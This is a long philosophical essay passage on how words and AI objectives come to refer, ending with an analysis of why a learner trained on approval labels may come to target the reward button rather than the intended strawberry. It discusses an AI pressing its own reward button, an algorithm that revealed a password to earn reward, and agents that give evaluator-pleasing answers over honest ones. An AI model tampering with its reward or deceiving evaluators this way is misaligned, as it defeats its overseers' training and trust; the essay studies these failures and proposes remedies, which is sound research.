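But the same comparison favours kinds narrower than "cat". If the animal is a Siamese, being a Siamese explains everything that being a cat explains, plus its pale coat and blue eyes. Its individual genome explains still more. Reinikainen requires only that a property explain the vast majority of what the speaker perceives, so being a cat and being a Siamese both qualify. He leaves open what happens when a sample has more than one super-explanatory property. Pointing at a tabby and a Persian as well would solve this problem, because being a Siamese explains nothing about them. How narrow the kind is then depends on how varied the samples are. If User1 bought all the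 strawberries from one farm that grew a single variety, the samples might fix reference to that variety and exclude wild strawberries.

Gold causes less trouble because the number of protons leaves so little for a narrower kind to explain. Other cases are harder:

*Higher biological groups.* Trout, sharks and lungfish descend from a common ancestor, but cows descend from that ancestor too, and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout. Ancestry therefore doesn't separate fish from other animals. Living in water explains the streamlined shape of many fish, but it also explains the shape of dolphins. "Fish" seems to be a good word for a group with no super-explanatory property of its own.

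*Artefacts.* Reinikainen discusses a thought experiment of Thomasson's in which ornithologists introduce the name "Key sparrow" for what seem to be birds in Florida but are robots planted by a birdwatcher. Thomasson thinks there are no Key sparrows in this case. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists accidentally named the robots, because a shared maker, design and function explain what the robots have in common. By the same reasoning, if User1 had unknowingly put only plastic strawberries from one factory on the pedestal, the objective would be about those, which a designer is unlikely to want. "Chair" raises a different problem, because chairs have countless makers, designs and materials, and their shared function explains why they have seats but not much else.

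*Social kinds.* Reinikainen says that "witch" referred to nothing, because no property of the accused explained why they belonged together. He does consider one property they shared: other people treated them as witches. Many social kinds are similar, since whether something is money or someone is a citizen depends largely on how people treat them. Reinikainen admits he doesn't know how much real similarity a group needs before a word can refer to it.

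A designer might well want an AI to promote human welfare. Good health, close friendships and reported satisfaction with life tend to go together, but they partly cause one another, and nobody has found a single property responsible for them all. Even if one brain state turned out to explain most of them, it would be odd to conclude that "welfare" had referred to that state all along. People disagree about whether welfare consists in feeling good, getting what one wants or something else, and a discovery about the brain would not show that one side had misunderstood the word.

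Reinikainen also concedes that he cannot rule out time-slices. A brief slice of whatever makes the animal a cat would have the same effects on the speaker as the whole.

Crane (2021), in *Two approaches to natural kinds*, gives reason to expect strains like these even within science. She argues that no single account can describe both the kinds that help scientists explain and predict things and the kinds a word could refer to by causal contact alone. She reports Carl Craver's argument that any cluster of properties takes part in several mechanisms, so scientists may lump things together or split them apart depending on which mechanism they consult. Where a mechanism begins and ends also depends partly on what they want to explain. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, whom she also discusses, gives the example of Newtonian fluids, which have constant viscosity. Physicists can make reliable predictions about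 these fluids even though no shared microscopic structure unites them, since viscosity comes from chemical bonds in a liquid and from density and temperature in a gas.

Godman and colleagues accept that real kinds are complicated, but think they usually have a core that the complications obscure. This view is well supported for chemical elements. But if Craver is right about much of the rest of science, there is often no answer to which property explains the others until someone specifies what needs explaining, and a purely causal theory was meant to work without anyone specifying that.

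### Putnam's swap

Putnam helped establish the causal theory of reference, but from the late 1970s he attacked the idea that causation could tie words to a mind-independent world. His target was the metaphysical realist, who holds that the world is as it is whatever anyone thinks, and that true statements correspond to it. Putnam imagined that science had produced an ideal theory that passed every test. According to his model-theoretic argument, we can't say that words refer to whatever makes this theory true, because far too many assignments of referents would do so.

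Devitt illustrates this with an interpretation on which "Nana" refers to the neighbour's dog, Fido, and "cat" refers to dogs. To see how it works, suppose a world has just two animals, Nana the cat and Fido the dog, and Nana chases Fido.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | Fido |
| "Fido" | Fido | Nana |
| "cat" | applies to Nana | applies to Fido |
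| "dog" | applies to Fido | applies to Nana |
| "chases" | holds of Nana and Fido, in that order | holds of Fido and Nana, in that order |

"Nana is a cat" is true on both interpretations, because the swap moves the name and the predicate together. So is "Nana chases Fido", and "Nana is a dog" is false on both. In general, let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the things in the world. For any thing $a$ and any set of things $P$,

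$$a \in P \iff \pi(a) \in \pi(P)$$

so every sentence keeps its truth value, however long the theory is. Adding more true sentences about cats will never rule out the swap.

A causal theorist would object that Nana, not Fido, causes people to say "Nana". Putnam replied that the word "causes" needs interpreting too, and the swap can be extended to cover it. Let *causes\** be the relation that Fido bears to an utterance whenever Nana causes that utterance. If the swapped interpretation assigns causes\* to the word "causes", "Nana causes people to say 'Nana'" is still true.

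Devitt's answer, that causation itself fixes reference, seems right as far as it goes. By 1997 he thought it was incomplete, because someone could use the roundabout causal links between "cat" and dogs to define a rival relation, reference\*. A causal theorist therefore has to say what is special about reference. Devitt compares fatherhood with a made-up relation, being the father of\*, which holds between Bill Clinton and Newt Gingrich. Fatherhood explains certain resemblances between two people, but the made-up relation explains nothing. Reference likewise helps to explain actions, such as the woman's stroking Nana, and why people have the thoughts they do, whereas reference\* explains neither.

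In another reply, Putnam defined properties called cat\* and mat\* so that, as things actually are, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees, but "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" are true in exactly the same possible situations. He concluded that the two sentences describe the same event, which must have the same causal connections under either description. Devitt answers that even if the events did have the same causal connections, it would not follow that cats and cherries do. Putnam also argued that the difference between a cause and a background condition reflects human interests. Devitt assumes that nature provides some basis for the relevant causal distinctions, and admits that he has nothing interesting to say in defence of this assumption. He adds that giving it up would threaten not just reference but every property that psychologists, economists and historians explain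 causally.

Devitt has the stronger argument here, because the swapped interpretation ignores which animal the woman actually met, but his answer does not solve the qua problem. Putnam's argument still applies to a designer who tries to fix an objective solely by adding sentences to its specification, because nothing would then determine what the words in those sentences refer to.

### Lewis's favoured properties

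In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers describes David Lewis's response to Putnam. Lewis agreed that reference requires more than fitting a theory, but he didn't think causation was the missing constraint. In his view, causation matters only where speakers take it to matter, as when they use "Gödel" for whoever is responsible for their use of that name. He proposed instead that some properties are better candidates for reference than others, whatever anyone thinks about them.

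The better candidates are the more *natural* ones. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental properties of physics, and how natural any other property is depends roughly on how easily one could define it in terms of those. The right interpretation of a language best combines naturalness with fit to what speakers believe. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism, because natural properties attract words.

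On this view, "gold" refers to the element rather than the mixed class of gold and fool's gold, and "plus" means addition rather than Kripke's contrived function "quus". Naturalness also counts against Putnam's swap. This is less obvious because dogs are as natural a class as cats, but the swap also has to reinterpret all the other words. "Purrs" would stand for the property of being swapped with an animal that purrs. A language about such properties is much less natural overall than one about purring and chasing.

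Naturalness is less useful for choosing between "cat" and "mammal". Both are far from fundamental physics, and it is hard to say which is closer. If one were clearly more natural, that would raise a different problem, which Papic presents as an objection to a theory Penelope Maddy sketched in 1984. Maddy suggested that patterns of activity in a person's brain determine what the person is responding to when they name something. Since such a pattern can misfire, as when a distant cow looks like a horse, she added that the word refers to the natural kind that figures in the best scientific explanation of the pattern. Papic grants that this would make reference determinate if Maddy's assumptions were true. But it is then hard to see how people could name anything except the most natural kind their brains were detecting, and they have words for pets, weeds and puddles.

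Lewis can avoid this result because fit with speakers' beliefs counts as well as naturalness. A word that speakers apply to cats but not to dogs fits "cat" better than "mammal", so it can mean "cat" even if that kind is less natural. But then speakers' usage separates the two kinds, and naturalness only excludes stranger candidates.

Chalmers doubts that naturalness constrains reference independently of speakers. He asks whether it could ever overrule the judgements of speakers who knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, because a rectangle is simpler than the continent's actual outline, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe's borders are. Chalmers finds this unattractive and says the linguistic evidence gives it little support. If naturalness could never overrule such judgements, it seems to matter only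 because speakers already care about it. When people learned about fool's gold, for example, they decided for themselves that it was not gold. They seem to care about naturalness a good deal with "mass", less with "weight" and hardly at all with "Canberra", and it would be a strange coincidence if an independent constraint varied in the same way.

Lewis's defenders could say that naturalness only breaks ties between interpretations that fit speakers' beliefs equally well. Chalmers replies that naturalness would then need to settle the referent of only one word, "natural", because speakers could use that word in their own descriptions to settle the rest. He finds this picture pleasing but odd. He thinks causation faces the same dilemma and also matters mainly through what speakers accept. The problem Putnam exploited still requires some constraint from outside speakers' theories, and Chalmers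 looks for it chiefly in conscious experience and in how people reason with their concepts. He gives naturalness a limited role where a speaker's dispositions don't settle the referent or are mistaken. For example, someone who insists that 65 + 78 = 5 because of a lapse in reasoning may still mean addition by "plus".

Chalmers's argument is persuasive about established words such as "gold", because we can consult the judgements of informed speakers. We can infer less from it about learners who have no settled judgements yet. A small child or a newly trained AI system may have no disposition either way about most unfamiliar cases, and naturalness could then play a large role rather than the limited one Chalmers gives it.

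Lewis's natural properties and Reinikainen's super-explanatory properties are both type constraints that come from the world. Reinikainen can still call his theory purely causal because his constraint consists of causal facts and applies whether or not anyone thinks of it.

The world does not obviously supply the rule that a word must follow its favoured divisions. A chemist and a jeweller might each introduce a word using the same nugget. The chemist would stop applying her word to anything that turned out to have a different number of protons. The jeweller, who sells costume pieces, would apply his to anything that looked the same. It seems wrong to say that the jeweller's word excludes fool's gold because of a fact about protons that he would consider irrelevant. Putnam made a similar allowance when he imagined creatures on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry,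 and said that whether they were tigers depended on the context. Reinikainen disagrees and says that they would not be tigers.

Reinikainen could reply that the jeweller has a description in mind, "whatever looks like this", and that a word refers to the deeper property only when no description interferes. That may be how people usually name things, but a designer would still need a reason to expect an AI system to treat a sample as a guide to something hidden, as people do. Research on "natural latents" examines when differently built learners would find the same hidden variables, but a system could find the right variable and still disregard it, as the jeweller disregards the number of protons.

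## Function, training history and design as what fixes the referent

The chemist and the jeweller introduced their words with the same nugget but for different purposes. The internal states of animals and machines can also have purposes, or at least functions, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Since the 1980s, several philosophers have tried to explain what a mental state is about by the function that evolution, learning or a designer gave it. They turned to functions partly because, on a simple causal theory, a mental state is about whatever causes it, so it can never be mistaken.

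### Horses and cows at night

Suppose horses trigger a certain state in an animal's brain, and on dark nights cows trigger it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about horses and cows-at-night, so an animal that takes a cow for a horse has made no mistake. Any further cause also becomes part of what the state is about, so the state can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The strawberry button has the same problem. If User2 presses it at dusk for a plastic strawberry, then "whatever causes the press" includes plastic strawberries at dusk, so her press was correct.

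Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, describes the usual remedy, which is to let causes fix content only under certain conditions and to allow for error everywhere else. Fodor compared the causal links themselves. Cows trigger the state only because horses do, since an animal that ignored horses would also ignore cows that looked like them. But horses would still trigger the state if cows never did. On Fodor's theory, known as asymmetric dependence, a state $r$ is about $H$ if $H$ causes $r$ and, for every other cause $C$:

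- if $H$ did not cause $r$, $C$ would not cause it either;
- if $C$ did not cause $r$, $H$ still would.

In 1990 Fodor added that $H$ must actually have caused $r$ at some point. The animal does not have to think of $H$ under any category.

The main difficulty is that the state might be about the look of a horse, through which both horses and cows trigger it, rather than about horses. If horses came to look different, they would stop triggering the state but the old look would still trigger it, so by Fodor's test the state is about the look. But horses would also stop triggering the state if the animal lost all interest in them. It would then soon ignore the look as well, so by the same test the state is about horses. Fodor needs a reason to prefer the second way of breaking the link between horses and the state, and the obvious reason, that the animal uses the state to deal with horses,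 appeals to a function.

Fodor can reply that an animal recognises horses by sight, smell and sound, so no single look plays this part. This reply works much better for people, who have many ways of finding out whether something is a horse, than for a system with one webcam.

### What a state was selected for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Teleosemantics applies this idea to content: a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to track or bring about. *Making AI Intelligible* gives the example of a cat that can represent birds, and so eats better and leaves more offspring than one that can't. The theory allows for error because a state can have a function that it fails to perform. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, and the cat's state still has the function of tracking birds when a falling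 leaf triggers it.

Fred Dretske developed a version based on learning within a single lifetime. For example, a rat might get food if it presses a lever while a light is on. The light triggers an internal state $N$, and $N$ triggers the press. On Dretske's account, $N$ came to control the press because it indicated that the light was on, which is when pressing produced food. Learning thereby gave $N$ the function of indicating the light, so $N$ misrepresents when something else triggers it.

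In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that this version faces a dilemma about how closely $N$ must have matched its referent $F$ during learning. Dretske at first required a perfect match, $P(F \mid N) = 1$. This rules out many candidates, but real learners never meet that standard because they make mistakes throughout training. If a looser match is enough, too many candidates qualify. A state that controls how a bird catches flies will match "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck", each to some degree, and reinforcement is sensitive only to how well each predicts the reward. Dretske saw that, without a determinate function, a theorist could excuse any error by changing what the state was supposed to indicate.

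A teleosemanticist can answer that being food explains why catching flies helped the bird, whereas being small and dark does not. But this explanation may lead further than intended, since on Ruth Millikan's theory, according to Mendelovici, a state that food triggers may represent a good source of nutrients. Karen Neander, who studied the research on frogs' brains, preferred contents closer to appearances. Both start from an animal's evolutionary history but disagree about how far along the causal chain its states refer, so appealing to selection has not removed the depth ambiguity. The animal's thoughts don't supply a category, so the restriction on kinds has to come from what selection was sensitive to, and selection cannot separate two properties if having one rather than the other never made a difference.

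### An agent trained by reward

An objective is more like a desire than a belief, because it is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. If a man wants a strawberry and gets a plastic one, his desire is unsatisfied. A theory of objectives therefore has to specify what would satisfy them.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske holds that the object of a desire is whatever the desire makes reinforcing. Food makes a hungry rat more likely to repeat what it has just done, but it doesn't have this effect on a full rat. Hunger makes food reinforcing, so on this account it is a desire for food. The rat doesn't need a description of food or a category for it.

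The account seems made for reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards an agent for some of its actions. Suppose that an agent fetches objects for the pedestal and that User2's button supplies the reward:

1. The agent receives a camera image $s$ and takes an action $a$, such as carrying a strawberry to the pedestal.
2. User2 sees the strawberry and presses the button, which the training program records as a reward $R = 1$.
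3. The program adjusts the agent's internal settings $\theta$ to make $a$ more likely when the agent next receives a similar image. One simple rule is $\Delta\theta = \alpha R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ given image $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.
4. After many repetitions, the makers stop the training and put the agent to work.

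The updates depend on the score, and the strawberry does not appear in the rule. If User1 leaves a strawberry in place but someone disconnects the button, the program reinforces nothing. If someone presses the button over an empty pedestal, the program reinforces whatever the agent has just done. So if the reinforcer fixes the object of the desire, that object is the score received rather than the task done. A similar question arises for rats, since saccharin reinforces their behaviour without nourishing them.

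But Dretske's account does not show that the deployed agent wants a high score. The rat's own hunger makes food reinforcing, whereas the training program makes the score reinforcing for the agent. That program is not part of the deployed agent, which may never have received $R$ as an input. At most, the agent and the program together had a desire for the score. Once training stops, nothing reinforces the agent's behaviour, so on Dretske's account it has no desires, even if it keeps fetching strawberries. Experiments are needed to find out what such agents actually pursue.

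The makers, as well as the training program, do some of the selecting, because they choose which trained agent to keep. If they cut open what each agent delivers and discard the agents that deliver plastic, the one they keep exists partly because it delivers fruit, just as hearts exist because they pump. If they look only at average scores, it exists because it scores well. So there is a fact about whether they selected it for the task or for the score, and it depends on what they checked. Careful checks settle depth better than kind. Cutting the fruit open reveals plastic, but it doesn't show whether the makers were selecting for strawberries in general or only for the variety User1 bought.

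*Making AI Intelligible* lists three places to look for an AI system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own survival or the machine equivalent, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. These could easily differ for the strawberry agent. Its designers intended it to fetch strawberries, but it may stay in service because it keeps User2 happy. The book does not choose between the three.

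### Training that was wrong from the start

Accounts based on a system's history have trouble with errors the system has made throughout that history. Mendelovici calls such errors reliable misrepresentation, which means getting things wrong in the same way nearly every time. She compares it to an aptitude test that gives people the same result whenever they take it but does not measure aptitude. If objects turned out to have no colours, seeing a car as red would be an error of this sort, but it would still help the owner find the car in a car park. On a theory that takes content from whatever helped an animal to flourish, the owner would then have to count as seeing the car correctly.

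The same applies to training. If User1 had supplied only plastic strawberries, an account based on training history would imply that the agent is right to fetch them. Its designers would say it had been wrong from the start. They would need a standard from outside the training, and the obvious one is what they intended. But someone who intends to get strawberries is already thinking of a kind of fruit. So the designers' category fixes the referent here, not the causal link between strawberries and button presses.

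The designers' intentions can also fix the referent when the training history doesn't settle it. *Making AI Intelligible* describes programmers who have a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and want one that recognises eiders. Instead of retraining it, they use another program to rewrite its settings from a description of an eider's colouring. The new network reliably picks out eiders, although no eider played any part in its training. The book leaves open whether the network's outputs are about eiders. If they are, the programmers' description and purpose make them so.

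A designer's intentions determine what a system is supposed to do. A stopped clock, for example, is still supposed to tell the time because its maker intended it to. But these intentions don't put anything about strawberries inside the agent. An agent that pushes the button is a faulty strawberry-fetcher by this standard, and calling it faulty doesn't explain or predict its behaviour.

### A system that detects its own errors

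Buckner looks for a standard of error inside the system, in what it would later correct. Many animals, and some neural networks, constantly predict what they will sense next and revise their internal states when the predictions fail. A bird that takes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and hears none. The missing quack is evidence of a mistake, even if the bird doesn't know that the object is a decoy. After enough such mistakes, the bird relies less on features that decoys share with ducks.

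On this theory, a state is about whatever property it would be likely to track better if the system revised it through error-correcting learning in its environment. A state can therefore be about ducks even if decoys still trigger it. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. He counts this as a mistaken thought about cats because she was on course to learn to tell tigers from cats, though she could not do so yet. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets, however often they turn out not to be flies, is not on course to learn the difference, so its state is not about flies in this sense.

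A category need not be specified in advance. In Buckner's model network, the internal layer has fewer units than the input, so the layer has to merge patterns that predict the same things and separate those that predict different ones. Its states tend to correspond to clusters of features that reliably occur together, which for simple animals are usually natural kinds. The restriction on kinds comes partly from the world, as in Reinikainen's theory, and partly from the learner's limited capacity.

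The theory has been of some use in experiments. Psychologists had argued for two decades about whether apes and birds represent what others *see* or only which way their eyes point. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole to learn where food was hidden, then steal it. The ravens later hid their own food near an open peephole, with only recorded sounds of another raven behind it. They guarded the food as though a rival could see them. Because no eyes were visible, this counts in favour of the view that ravens represent what others see, though Buckner reports that some sceptics remain unconvinced.

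A real strawberry left on a pedestal goes mouldy, unlike a plastic one. A system that predicted mould and found none could start to tell the two apart without User2's help. If someone cleared the pedestal every evening, the system would never get this evidence, and its state would be about both unless something else revealed the difference. A system that its makers no longer allow to learn is in the same position as the frog.

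Buckner excludes networks that learn from labels or corrections supplied by someone else, because that person has already decided what counts as an error, which a theory of content should explain. Button presses are corrections of this kind, so his theory does not cover a system that learns from them alone. It suits a world-model that learns by predicting its own observations. But prediction errors are not failures to achieve a goal, and an agent that could tell real strawberries from plastic ones might still deliver the plastic ones. The theory might identify what the agent's internal variable for strawberries is about, but that would not make the variable the agent's objective.

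### SmartCredit and Lucie

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote *Making AI Intelligible* to show that causal theories of reference could apply to AI once philosophers removed the parts that fit only humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that learned from millions of past credit cases, each scored by a human assessor. A bank gives SmartCredit a huge file on a customer, Lucie. SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which makes her high risk, so the bank refuses her a mortgage.

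Names play little part in SmartCredit's calculations, and the facts in the file can't reliably determine whom its output is about, because some are probably wrong and they may fit nobody. Cappelen and Dever borrow an idea from Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it. On their account, the output is about Lucie if most of the important information in the file came from her, however much of it is false. The dominant source can change. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the villagers mistake a newly arrived stranger for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the youth, but as the villagers learn more about the stranger, it comes to refer to him.

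What counts as dominant depends on what the people interpreting the system care about. Cappelen and Dever imagine a detective program whose file covers a whole crime family's activities. Its verdict of "guilty" could be about the organisation or particular members, and the facts in the file came from both. They suggest choosing the interpretation that would give the system's users the most knowledge. In effect, the users supply the category "organisation" or "person", although nobody put it into the program.

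They also give another explanation of how the output comes to be about being *high risk*, based on the labels used in training. Suppose Pat, a programmer, labels thousands of past borrowers and wrongly marks three of them, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output is about the property that all the borrowers with that label share, it is about being "high risk or one of A, B and C", which is the disjunction problem again. If it is about the property that Pat meant to mark, it is about being high risk, but then the kind comes from Pat's own concept.

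The formula that penalises errors during training can also affect what an output is about. If SmartCredit gives a high-risk person a 0.1 per cent chance of being high risk instead of 1 per cent, the penalty rises by half under log loss but by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score, another common formula. Cappelen and Dever consider the proposal that an output is about the simplest property that keeps the penalty low. On this proposal, if SmartCredit often made extreme errors about bitcoin speculators, its output might be about being high risk under one formula and about being "a bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk" under the other. Requiring the simplest property is itself a restriction on kinds, and without it far more properties would fit.

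Choosing between interpretations by what users would learn is reasonable for a credit score, which exists to inform people, but it is a poor way to decide what an objective is about. "It wants strawberries" might be the most informative description of an agent for years and still fail to predict what the agent would do once it could reach the button.

Cappelen and Dever give their own reason for treating the two questions separately. They imagine a bank that first trains a program to spot loans that borrowers won't repay, then penalises it by how much each mistake costs, and finally judges it only by the bank's overall financial health. One could say that its "yes" now means "this loan will improve the bank's finances". They compare the program to a human adviser who gets good results and, when asked what he looks for in an application, says he looks for loans that will improve the bank's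 finances. His employers would feel he was holding something back. He must be looking for some other property, and the bank's goal is only his *reason* for looking for it.

The comparison seems right, and it means that an account of what a program detects does not automatically cover what it aims at. It also leaves the goal unexplained, because the program receives information about the bank's financial health as a figure in the accounts, and nothing in the story determines whether its goal concerns the bank's health or the figure.

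### Words inherited from training text

A designer can now often state an objective in English to a system built on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word. People disagree about whether the word "strawberry" refers to strawberries when such a model produces it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared language models to a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the people talking over it. They thought the octopus could not know what "coconut" means because it has never seen a coconut.

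Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, replies that reference requires less than this. On Kripke's theory, a speaker can rely on a chain of earlier speakers, and the people who wrote the training text were links in such chains. Kripke also requires a new speaker to intend to keep the reference fixed, and Koch assumes that language models have no intentions. But Koch argues that the intention matters only because it keeps later use continuous with earlier use, and that a model's design does this instead, because its makers built it to use words as they are used in the training text. Given that design, the model's words refer as long as it does not set out to use them differently, as the man who named his aardvark "Napoleon" did.

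Koch adds that the argument also works on Evans's theory, if statistics about which words accompany a name count as information associated with it. Those statistics come from text that people wrote, and Obama is the dominant source of what those people believed about him.

The argument extends to words for kinds, which do involve a category, as "water" involved "liquid". But the model doesn't have to supply the category, because human speakers already have. If Koch is right, an instruction to fetch a strawberry is as precise as English is, which is usually enough to distinguish strawberries from fruit in general, red things and plastic. The instruction therefore leaves much less ambiguity about the kind than pressing a button does.

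Koch draws a conclusion only about what the words refer to, and does not argue that the model itself refers to anything by using them. What the words refer to also doesn't settle what the model's objective is. A dishonest shopkeeper who promises strawberries but means to deliver plastic ones has still made a promise about strawberries. Likewise, a model could receive an instruction about strawberries, and even repeat it in words that refer to strawberries, while working towards something else. If its makers then train it by rewarding the deliveries that User2 approves of, the updates will depend on her approval, whatever the word in the instruction refers to.

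## Why labelled examples favour the cause nearest the label

User2's approval, like her button presses, comes at the end of a chain of causes. If a learner tries to predict the presses as accurately as it can, a cause close to the button will usually serve it better than the strawberry will. Yudkowsky's argument for this, on Arbital, is about what a learner can infer from the signal, and it needs no theory of reference:

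1. The learner looks for the concept that best separates the scenes with a press from the scenes without one.
2. The strawberry affects the button only through later links in the chain, such as User2's belief.
3. A concept about a later link therefore already takes the strawberry into account, because any difference the strawberry makes to the press has to pass through that link.
4. A concept about an earlier link can't take later events into account. Yudkowsky imagines that User2 slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. Nothing about strawberries explains that press, and nor does anything User2 believed.
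5. The later concept therefore predicts the presses at least as well as the earlier one, and better if something goes wrong in between.
6. Once a learner understands the whole chain, its most accurate concept is "whatever presses the button".

Steps 2 to 5 are a case of a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $S$ be whether there is a strawberry on the pedestal, $B$ whether User2 believes there is one, $P$ whether anything presses the button, and $L$ the label. If each affects the label only through the next, then

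$$H(L \mid P) \le H(L \mid B) \le H(L \mid S)$$

where $H(L \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows $S$. The label simply records the press, so $H(L \mid P)$ is zero.

### A thousand trials with ten mistakes

Suppose that User2 labels 1,000 scenes and gets 10 of them wrong. One can score a hypothesis by the probability it gives to the labels that actually occurred. "Strawberry, with 1% error" gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and each mistaken one a probability of 0.01, so the logarithm of its total probability is

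$$990 \ln 0.99 + 10 \ln 0.01 \approx -56.0$$

The button hypothesis predicts every press, so it scores zero. The strawberry hypothesis is therefore 56 nats (81 bits) worse, which makes the labels about $2 \times 10^{24}$ times more probable under the button hypothesis.

User2's belief comes in between. Suppose that six of the mistakes were wax strawberries that fooled her, and the other four were slips of the hand. The belief hypothesis then explains the wax strawberries but not the slips:

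| What the label depends on | Mistakes left unexplained | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| a strawberry on the pedestal | 10 | 81 bits |
| User2's belief that there is one | 4 | 38 bits |
| a press of the button | 0 | 0 bits |

A learner must also weigh how plausible each hypothesis was before it saw any labels. A common rule halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Under this rule, the strawberry hypothesis remains more probable only if the button hypothesis takes over 81 more bits to describe, which is about ten letters of ordinary computer text. Describing User2 and her button from scratch would take far more than that. But a system that already has a detailed model of the room only needs to pick them out within it, which might take far fewer bits. Yudkowsky particularly worries that the strawberry could be the more probable hypothesis throughout development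 and stop being so once the AI understands User2's psychology.

At the same rate of mistakes, the shortfall grows with the number of trials, reaching 808 bits at 10,000, so enough data will outweigh any fixed penalty on the button hypothesis. With a single mistake in 1,000 trials, the shortfall is only 11 bits. If User2 makes no mistakes, both hypotheses can predict every label perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

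These figures assume that the learner can observe what caused each mistake, which is often unrealistic. For example, a webcam pointed at the pedestal doesn't show the banana peel. If the learner can tell wax from fruit but can't see the control room, it can predict the six wax mistakes but not the four slips. The advantage of looking past the strawberry then falls from 81 bits to 43. If the learner can't recognise the wax either, there is no advantage.

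In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between mistakes a learner can predict and mistakes that are only noise. They study how to train an AI to report its honest beliefs about things its evaluators can't check. In one of their examples, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

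Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that scores as well as possible under any change of circumstances, gives the answers that the evaluator would accept, not the honest ones. This is because the evaluator's judgement determines the score. If the mistakes are noise, honest answers may still score best. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either kind of agent, provided that the training method doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others. Real training methods do, but nobody can yet say with confidence which agents they favour in a given case. The proofs also assume that each question unambiguously refers to a variable that the developers and the agent share, so they concern what an agent learns to do when the reference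 of the questions is already settled.

### Pressing the button to find out

A learner that can act could try to separate two causes that normally occur together by producing one without the other, as scientists often do. If the AI presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the label is positive, because the label records presses. A plastic strawberry that fools User2 also gets a positive label, while a real strawberry gets a negative one if something has jammed the button. Each result counts against the strawberry, and the first and last also count in favour of the button.

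These experiments are a sound way to find out what causes the label, and the strawberry does cause it only through the button. They mislead the learner only if it takes this result to show what User1 and User2 meant. A press is evidence of what they meant as long as User2 decides when to press, and the AI's experiment takes that decision away from her.

The same problem can arise without a button. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* mentions an algorithm that was supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It was rewarded when the user entered the right password, so it had an incentive to tell the user the password. The paper also describes "uninfluenceable" learning processes, which an agent can't manipulate at all, so that learning a reward function resembles ordinary updating on evidence. An AI that can reach User2's button doesn't meet this condition, because it can manipulate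 what it learns from.

### Three remedies

Yudkowsky discusses three ways round the problem. The first is *conservatism*, where the AI sticks closely to what earned positive labels before. If User1 always bought the strawberries at one supermarket, the AI buys the same brand at the same supermarket. The designer then doesn't have to settle what the objective refers to, because a supermarket strawberry is a strawberry, User2 will think it is one, and she will press the button. But the designer still has to say in what respects a new case must resemble the old ones, since on the webcam a good plastic copy looks more like the training examples than a wild strawberry does.

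Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, describes a more exact version in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. His agent keeps a set of hypotheses that fit its observations fairly well, and judges each plan by the one that predicts the worst result. The agent rejects pressing the button directly because that does well under the button hypothesis but badly under the strawberry hypothesis, while getting a real strawberry does well under both.

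This works only while the strawberry hypothesis remains in the set. After ten mistakes whose causes the agent could see, that hypothesis may look $10^{24}$ times less probable than its rival, so the agent could easily have dropped it. A designer could tell the agent to keep very improbable hypotheses. But the set would then also include hypotheses under which supermarket strawberries are worthless, so the agent might find no plan acceptable.

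The second remedy is for the AI to ask which concept its makers meant. Yudkowsky points out that it would have to ask in words, or by describing imaginary cases in detail, because a real plastic strawberry would fool User2 again. If the AI tells her that the object is plastic, she will say no, however good it looks.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a small test in which an agent called ACE could ask a person which goal was correct. The test used a video game whose training levels did not separate getting a coin from going to the right. ACE showed the person images of two possible reward functions and received a one-bit answer indicating the correct one. It then went straight for the coin in a level where the standard agent avoided some monsters and missed the coin. A more cautious variant that got no answer tried to achieve both goals. These results are encouraging, but both candidate goals were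 events in the game, and the agent had no way to influence the person's answer.

An answer in words also depends on the AI already knowing what those words refer to. User2's "no, not plastic ones" helps only if the AI connects "plastic" with the right part of its world-model. Asking works much as the hybrid theory says naming does, by using words that already have referents to narrow down a new referent.

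The third remedy is to bar the learner from explaining labels through User2 or the button. In the example, this means accepting the 81-bit shortfall. Unlike a fixed penalty, a ban does not weaken as data accumulate, but the learner may get round it by building a model of User2 into its concept of a strawberry. Yudkowsky suggests a few defences: rules that force everything the learner infers about User2 into one part of its model, a cap on the complexity of the strawberry concept once the learner has it roughly right, and monitoring for concepts that grow suspiciously elaborate. He also proposes testing them in a toy environment with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and a button that the AI can learn to press.

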